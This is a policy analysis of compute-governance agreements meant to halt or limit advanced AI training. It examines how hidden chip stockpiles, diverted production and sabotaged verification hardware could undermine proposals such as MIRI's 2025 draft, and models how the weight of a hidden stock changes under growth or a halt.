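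Aarne and Petrie list stockpiles of chips made without this device among the main ways to get around the scheme, whether the owner collects chips that are still legal or makes new ones in secret. They want an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, so that unprotected chips are at least on record. They think the agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. They accept that malicious actors would get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but don't expect this to prevent control of the most powerful models.

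By that standard, it would be enough for hidden chips to become comparable to other loose computing power that the agreement already tolerates, such as graphics cards in gaming computers. The example stock would fit this category poorly at first, because its 100,000 H100s have one owner and can work together on a single job, whereas gaming cards belong to millions of people and have slow connections and little memory.

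Relative weight is also a misleading measure in such an agreement, because declared chips can't do forbidden training if the guarantees work. After five years of growth, the hidden H100s might be a few thousandths of a percent of the world's capacity but nearly all of the capacity that could train a forbidden model. Growth in declared capacity would then help only to the extent that people could use the declared chips for defence. The guarantees would also reduce the supply of dry tinder, unless a government could disable them after seizing the chips.

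This approach does help inspectors recognise a violation. Once every legitimate AI chip carries the device, an inspector who finds a rack of chips without it doesn't have to work out what they have been computing. How soon every legitimate chip carries it depends on turnover. If all new chips carried the device from the first day, capacity grew 2.6-fold a year and 2% of old chips failed annually, the old chips without it would make up 38% of declared capacity after one year, 14% after two and 5% after three.

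The device won't be ready on the first day, though. MIRI expects that hardware able to resist a competent government would take two to five years to develop. It hopes that engineers could then add the hardware to existing chips in a year or two, if inspectors already knew where those chips were. If development took three years and growth continued, there would be about 350 million H100e of unprotected chips by then, instead of 20 million. If production stopped, no new chips would replace old ones, and engineers would have to retrofit every chip still in use.

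Retrofitting would also work as a second inventory, because a technician would have to handle each declared chip. This could expose an owner that had declared chips it didn't have, but not one that had left chips out, because no technician would visit a site that wasn't on the list.

### MIRI's draft: development stops

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's 2025 draft, would create a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

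The ban begins below the training scale of many existing models. MIRI's draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B with about 5×10^24. MIRI chose a low ceiling because nobody knows what scale of training will become dangerous, and because better methods keep making models more capable at any given scale. The parties could change both thresholds later.

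The example stock would pass the lower threshold in about four minutes and the upper one, 10^24 FLOP, in about seven hours. After five years, it would need just under eight hours to reach the upper threshold with losses of 2% a year, or eleven hours with losses of 9%. Waiting for the chips to wear out would therefore do almost nothing to enforce this ceiling. If those rates held for twenty years, between 15,000 and 67,000 of the chips would still work.

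Breaking the ceiling wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, since anybody can already download DeepSeek-R1. The danger is that a secret project would build something better than any existing model. This is easier during a halt, because the project doesn't have to keep up with leading developers' growing training runs. A project with 0.5% of the world's capacity would eventually overtake companies that weren't allowed to use theirs for training.

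MIRI's draft therefore relies on other measures for hidden chips. One is a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence or could undermine verification, which inspectors would enforce partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If the ban worked completely, the computation needed for a dangerous task would stop falling, and the example stock's absolute weight would decline by 10% over five years at a 2% annual failure rate. Hidden chips would then resemble hidden plutonium, because the stock would shrink slowly and the amount needed would stay fixed.

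A research ban is harder to verify than a limit on data centres, because a new training method can begin as a few pages of notes and researchers could test it on small models. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner could keep outside a monitored facility, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. A run below 10^22 FLOP would break the research ban if its purpose was to develop a forbidden method, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval.

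MIRI's proposal would also require owners to consolidate every larger group of chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and list this requirement only for MIRI's. MIRI has also considered staggered deadlines. Owners would declare and centralise data centres of more than 100,000 H100e within ten days and those of more than 10,000 within the next thirty, with later dates for smaller sites. This would give intelligence agencies time to extend their search to smaller sites, but MIRI concedes that it would also give governments more time to hide chips.

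The draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit an undeclared site because another party suspects it. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined include such inspections. They would be most useful against a single large site, since one good tip might expose the entire example stock. If the owner had divided the stock among 6,250 buildings, each successful inspection would find 16 chips.

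### Relative weight under growth and under a halt

The table shows the example stock's relative weight if 2% of its chips fail each year. The stock starts at 0.5% of 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's Li reported the 2.6-fold annual growth rate for the latest year, and Plan A's 200 million H100e in 2029 implies the 2.15-fold rate.

| Declared capacity after the agreement begins | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
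|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.6-fold a year | 0.19% | 0.027% | 0.004% |
| Grows 2.15-fold a year | 0.23% | 0.047% | 0.010% |
| Stays constant, with broken chips replaced | 0.49% | 0.47% | 0.45% |
| Falls by 2% a year, with no replacements | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Falls by half over five years | 0.56% | 0.71% | 0.90% |

If the declared stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the hidden stock's relative weight falls by a factor of about 130 in five years. A tenth of the hidden chips fail in that time, and new declared chips account for the rest of the decline. If production stops and declared chips fail at the same rate as hidden ones, the hidden stock's relative weight doesn't change. A hidden reserve of tritium likewise keeps its share of the total, because all tritium decays at the same rate.

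In the last row, the agreement requires the parties to scrap chips, and the stock's relative weight nearly doubles even though some of its own chips have failed. Switching declared chips off would have a similar effect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, MIRI's draft would require owners to power down hardware if inspectors could not verify its use. If that applied to half of the world's chips, the example stock would immediately equal 1% of the capacity still in use.

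People discussing Plan A noticed the same contrast when they compared it with a plan to dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. A secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little geopolitical advantage under Plan A, but it might gain some if nobody else could build more GPUs.

MIRI's draft doesn't have to follow the constant row exactly. It tracks new chips and lets people keep using existing AI, and production caps are only one of the measures Koopmanschap and Barten find in it. The parties could in principle allow declared capacity to grow for inference only. This would reduce the relative weight of hidden chips and provide more computing power for defence, but a secret project could still overtake companies that had given up training.

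### The first months

Hidden chips have their greatest relative weight on the day an agreement begins, before newer declared chips dilute them, and that is also when inspectors know least about them. Smuggling investigations give some idea of how much inspectors could miss. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press investigations of diverted or missing chips totaling nearly 300,000 H100e, less than half its central estimate of the amount smuggled into China. Inspectors with legal powers should do better, but they would start from much the same evidence.

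A secret project could do a lot of computing before inspections were fully under way. In the forty days covered by the first two of MIRI's staggered deadlines, the example stock could perform 1.4×10^26 FLOP, about seven times the compute used to train GPT-4. In ninety days it could perform more than half the compute used to train Grok 4. The 500,000 H100e in Plan A's scenario could complete three training runs the size of Grok 4's in ninety days, and the equipment for monitoring declared data centres might still be a year or more away.

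Absolute weight could keep rising after those months if methods continued to improve, so the chips themselves wouldn't necessarily be most dangerous at the start. But a government that planned to cheat would then still have teams that had recently worked on leading models, their code, and perhaps a half-trained model it had officially abandoned. Using these quickly could be more attractive than waiting for better methods while inspectors kept searching.

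The date of the agreement also matters. A party that hid 0.5% of the world's chips at the end of 2025 would have had 100,000 H100e. Hiding the same share of the 200 million H100e that Plan A projects for 2029 would give it a million. The two hidden stocks would have the same relative weight on the first day, but the later one could do ten times as much computation. It could also run whatever models existed by then. Plan A's deal begins a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research in the scenario. Plan A considers secret projects much more worrying if governments wait until AI is already doing much of that research.

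### How well the parties would have to control new chips

All the falling figures in the table are based on a hidden stock that never grows. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when a party enters the agreement, if no new chips escape control afterwards. They would have inspectors follow each AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would refuse transfers outside the agreement by default and close any chip factory that inspectors couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think that this is feasible today, and that governments could halt production entirely if tracking failed, because so few companies make the essential equipment and parts.

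If capacity grew fast, diverting even a small share of new chips would be serious. If declared capacity rose from 20 million H100e to 52 million in the first year, factories would have to add 32 million, plus replacements for broken chips. A party that diverted 0.3% of this new capacity would gain about as much as the example stock provides, on newer chips. In the third year factories would add about 216 million, and diverting 0.05% would be enough. The hidden H100s would hardly matter by then, but a very small error in tracking new chips could create another hidden stock of the same size every year. A party could also gain chips by falsely reporting that declared ones had broken, unless the agreement required proof of their destruction.

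Production could also leak through sabotage. In an agreement that relied on flexHEGs, a manufacturer might secretly make devices with a flaw that let the buyer evade them. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking about one finished device in a thousand for thorough testing. The chance that at least one device from a flawed batch of n ends up in the sample is

1 − 0.999^n.

This gives about 10% for a batch of 100, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99% for 5,000. Large-scale sabotage would therefore be risky if the tests reliably recognised the flaw, but a few dozen compromised chips could easily get through. Sampling can't find chips removed before testing, so inspectors would still have to account for every chip the factory made.

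A government might instead build a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible for leading AI chips now because the plants are too large and complex. As algorithms improve, simpler chips might be enough, which would make a secret factory more practical. They expect such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centres that used its chips.

Even if production were perfectly controlled, one search wouldn't always be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a search successful when no unknown site has enough capacity to break the agreement, and the capacity needed falls as methods improve. Suppose inspectors find every site of more than 10,000 H100e in the first year, and the computation needed for a dangerous task falls by a factor of three each year. Two years later, a site of about 1,100 H100e could do what previously took 10,000, and the inspectors would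 have to search again for sites that were previously too small to matter. One search would be enough if it found everything, or if a research ban kept the needed capacity from falling.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that detecting hidden sites will become unworkable before monitoring declared ones does. Yet the eight proposals they compared put more effort into monitoring declared chips than into finding hidden ones, and two of the proposals list no measures for finding them.
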